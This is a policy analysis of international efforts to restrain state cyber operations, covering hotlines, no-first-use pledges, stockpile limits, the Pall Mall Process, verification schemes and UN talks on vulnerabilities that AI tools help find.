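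The Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States and Russia, adopted a set of voluntary measures in 2013 and expanded it to sixteen in 2016. They include naming contact points, consulting to avoid misunderstandings, and encouraging people to report vulnerabilities. James Shires of the research organisation Virtual Routes (2026) briefed the OSCE's cyber working group on AI and cybersecurity on 23 November 2026.

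A worldwide directory of contact points opened in May 2024. The UN tests it every six months by messaging each contact and checking for a reply, and in March 2025 it ran exercises in which states practised using it. In the 2025 UN report, states agreed that technical requests through the directory should be factual and objective. Russia has pressed for improvements to the directory, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAMIB, a Russian information security association.

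A hotline works by changing each side's estimate of the chance that the other will act first. In the earlier game, a state whose exploits last 3.5 years on average waits as long as it puts that chance below 40%. If it finds intruders in its networks and raises its estimate to 50%, it will act unless a call brings the estimate back to 30%. If exploits last a year, the state acts even if it is sure that its rival will wait, so a call makes no difference. Hotlines are therefore most useful while exploits still last several years.

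A state that calls a rival to explain its cyber activity also needs the rival to believe it. It would claim its hackers were only spying even if they were preparing an attack. Defensive work is easier to explain credibly. A state that suddenly patches and disconnects its networks may look as if it expects retaliation for an attack it is about to launch, and AI will make sudden repair campaigns more common. But if the state tells its rival which flaw prompted the work, the rival can check that explanation against the public patch.

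### Pledges not to go first

A pledge of no first use would bar a state from starting a cyber conflict but allow it to retaliate. Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, and Robert Knake proposed a limited version in their book *Cyber War* (2010). States would promise not to attack each other's civilian infrastructure first. The promise would lapse in a shooting war or after the other side's first cyberattack. States would also agree not to plant hidden code in civilian networks in peacetime, though they could still spy. The United States, China and Russia have made no such agreement with each other.

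A state that broke the pledge would have to lose more than it gained. If exploits last a year, a state gains 1.15 by going first instead of waiting. If the victim could identify the attacker only half the time, the penalty would have to be worth about 2.3. The gain from breaking the pledge grows as exploits' lives shorten, so a pledge that both sides could easily keep in 2017 might become hard to keep even if neither side's intentions changed.

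A pledge also needs an agreed starting point. After years of mutual intrusion, each government could argue that the other had already gone first. Clarke and Knake's version avoids part of this problem by excluding spying, but governments would then have to distinguish spying from planting code for later use.

### Limits on stockpiles

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called in 2017 for a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would have states report vulnerabilities to software makers instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials and experts, proposed a milder norm under which states would set up open procedures for deciding whether to disclose a flaw and would normally disclose it. Britain and the United States already claim to do this, but no major power has accepted a numerical limit on its exploits.

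A limit on stockpiles could increase the pressure to use exploits. Suppose two states agree to hold no more than five exploits each, and one of them finds ten new ones a year. If exploits last 6.9 years on average, that state loses fewer than one a year to rediscovery, so it has a surplus of about nine a year. It can report the surplus or use it, and a spy agency loses little by using it. If exploits last one year, the surplus falls to five, and if they last half a year, there is none. Unless the agreement also requires states to report the surplus unused, the limit therefore creates the most pressure to use exploits when they last longest, which is when expiry creates the least.

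AI also makes a limit on stored flaws less meaningful. A state that can find flaws on demand does not need to store many, so the agreement would also have to limit its search tools and computing power. Its defenders use the same tools to find and fix flaws.

### The trade in intrusion tools

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with companies that sell hacking tools and services. Its first declaration sets out four principles: accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. In April 2025 more than 20 states, not including China and Russia, endorsed a voluntary code of practice on how governments should regulate and buy such tools. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder*, an article on states' use of AI in cyberattacks, describes small coalitions of like-minded countries as instrumental in setting norms, and the Pall Mall Process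 is one of the clearest examples.

The process could make bought exploits last longer by keeping them away from careless customers. If four other customers each have a 10% chance of exposing a shared exploit in a year, there is a 66% chance that none of them will. With one other customer, the chance is 90%. Longer-lasting exploits would ease the "use it or lose it" pressure that Smeets described. The code would not prevent rediscovery by AI or affect exploits that agencies find on their own.

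At the UN, states agreed in 2025 that the market for intrusion tools and vulnerabilities was growing and that this could contribute to unintended escalation, but they could not agree on oversight. Digital Watch reports that South Africa, Australia, Pakistan and France favoured safeguards, while Iran thought states had not discussed them fully. China objected that a paragraph on commercial tools left out states, which it called the main source of threats. Russia doubted that using such tools for unauthorised access could ever be lawful.

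### Why exploits are hard to count

Inspectors can count missiles without making them useless, but an inspector who confirmed that an exploit works would learn which flaw to repair, and still could not rule out hidden copies. In his 2011 essay *Cybersecurity Treaties*, Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith cited the difficulty of verification as one reason to doubt that major powers would agree to real limits.

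The obstacle is much smaller for some arrangements than for others.

| Arrangement | What other states can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting flaws | Patches, and reports that makers confirm | Flaws the state kept |
| Sparing infrastructure | Power cuts and other damage | Planted access that nobody has used |
| Nuclear command off-limits | Intruders they catch | Intruders they miss |
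| Hotlines | Whether anyone answers | Whether the message is true |
| No first use | Attacks whose source they can identify | Preparations |
| Stockpile limits | Almost nothing | The stock |
| Pall Mall code | Published rules and action against sellers | Secret purchases |

The political scientist Joseph Nye argued in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) for a taboo on certain targets instead of certain weapons. The victim of a forbidden attack knows that it happened, so no one has to inspect arsenals, but the victim still has to show who did it. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that the politics of naming an attacker and states' use of proxies make it hard to hold anyone to account. The UN experts wrote in 2021 that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government, and that states should substantiate their accusations.

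Published counts of disclosed flaws would reduce the pressure a little. A state could not easily inflate its count, because software makers can confirm how many reports an agency sent them, but they have no way to confirm how many flaws it kept. The US count of 39 disclosed flaws for 2023 has this weakness.

A state could also publish a cryptographic hash, the kind of short code Anthropic used for its unfixed findings, each time an agency finds a flaw. When the state later reported the flaw, it would publish the original text, so anyone could check it against the hash and see how long the state had kept the flaw secret. The text would need some random characters, or a rival that found the same flaw might be able to recognise it from the hash. The number of hashes whose text was still unpublished would give a rough idea of how many flaws the state held. A state could add meaningless hashes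 to look stronger or leave some out to look more restrained, but a leak might expose the omissions if thieves published an exploit for a flaw that had no hash.

Spot checks provide limited assurance. Suppose a state promises to hold no exploits for nuclear command systems and publishes hashes for 20 flaws, one of which breaks the promise. A rival allowed to inspect five at random has a 25% chance of finding it, and the state loses the use of all five inspected flaws. If the state leaves the forbidden flaw off the list, the spot check cannot find it.

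In 2023, Thomas Reinhold and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt designed ExTRUST, a system in which states enter descriptions of the software flaws they hold. The system compares the descriptions under encryption and reveals only the flaws that more than one state holds. Each of those states then knows that a rival could use the flaw against it, so each has a reason to report it. The rest of their stocks stay secret, and no inspector has to trust a declared total.

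AI creates a new way to abuse such a system. A state could use a model to find thousands of flaws it did not already hold, enter them all, and learn which ones its rival holds. It could then patch its own networks and leave the rival with useless exploits. Limiting the number of entries would reduce this risk, as would requiring both states to report every match to the software's maker. With those protections, the comparison would remove the exploits most likely to expire anyway. It would also show both sides how much their stocks overlap, which RAND wanted to measure but could not.

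### Do the norms change anything?

Sceptics argue that governments agree only to what they already intended to do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* noted that the United States had been promoting the new norms on critical infrastructure, and that much of the rest repeated earlier texts. Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany's *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018) examined eleven major cyber operations and found that victims often kept silent or avoided saying which legal rule the attacker had broken. Meyer's *Global Cyber Security* (2026) argues that technology and great-power rivalry have moved faster than the development of norms.

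Defenders of the norms reply that a norm gives victims a shared basis for complaint, so breaking it damages the attacker's standing with more states. Governments do use norms this way. Romania told the UN in July 2026 that it had joined other EU states and allies that month in condemning hostile activity by groups it said Russia controlled. The condemnation shows that states will accept the diplomatic consequences of accusing an attacker, but there is no sign yet that it has changed Russia's behaviour.

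The best-known test of an agreement on cyber behaviour had a mixed result. In September 2015 the United States and China agreed not to hack companies to give their own firms a commercial advantage. The security company FireEye found in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had dropped sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and China was reorganising its armed forces. In 2018 the NSA's Rob Joyce said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The threat of penalties may have reduced the hacking more than the agreement did.

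The sceptics are probably right about wars and major crises, when a government cares more about the fighting than about its reputation. In quieter times, weaker norms could be enough. In the earlier model, a state lost little by keeping its old threshold when its exploits began to expire sooner, so modest diplomatic consequences could be enough to stop it from changing that threshold. But an attacker faces no such consequences if no victim notices the attack or names the attacker, so norms restrain destructive attacks better than spying or planted access.

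### The Global Mechanism and flaws that AI finds

The UN has replaced its temporary groups on ICT security with a permanent one, the Global Mechanism, which held an organisational session in March 2026. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that Russia disputed the choice of chair within minutes and insisted that every decision needs consensus. Russia still wants a binding treaty, while the United States and most European countries want to put the existing norms into practice first.

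At the first full session in July, several states, including France, Japan and Brazil, described AI as a tool that automates the discovery of vulnerabilities and lets less capable attackers do more, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Some delegations also asked the mechanism not to duplicate UN talks on governing AI. The requests for action that UNIDIR lists alongside the warnings about AI concern encryption that quantum computers can't break, not what governments may do with flaws that AI finds.

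A working group led by Australia and Egypt will discuss new technology and critical infrastructure. Its first meetings are scheduled for 7 to 11 December, according to the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital (2026). States can make recommendations there, but one objection could stop the mechanism from adopting any of them.

This year Melissa Hathaway called for governments and companies to coordinate disclosure and repair, which is the closest thing to a proposal on AI-found flaws. A small group of states could build on her call by promising that, until a patch is out, their military and intelligence agencies will not use any flaw they learn about through a reporting channel. The promise would cover notices like those OpenAI sends to governments, reports to the American clearinghouse, and reports that companies must make under Chinese and European law. Agencies would know that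 a patch for these flaws is coming, and a similar deadline seems to have hurried the Exchange attackers.

A state that promised not to exploit vulnerabilities disclosed in companies' notices would give up only exploits that patches would soon make useless, and it would keep those it had found for itself. Others could partly check whether it kept the promise. A company can word each government's notice slightly differently, so that a leaked copy identifies its source. It can also watch for attacks that begin soon after a notice goes out, as they did in the Exchange and SharePoint cases. A careful agency could still evade both methods by writing its own exploit and using it on a few targets.

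China would have the most to lose, because its 48-hour rule gives the government a steady supply of unpatched flaws. It would probably want something in return, such as fuller notice of the flaws that American companies find in software Chinese organisations use. Even without China, the promise would stop the states that made it from hurrying to use reported flaws, and companies would have less reason to fear that reporting a flaw puts their customers at risk.
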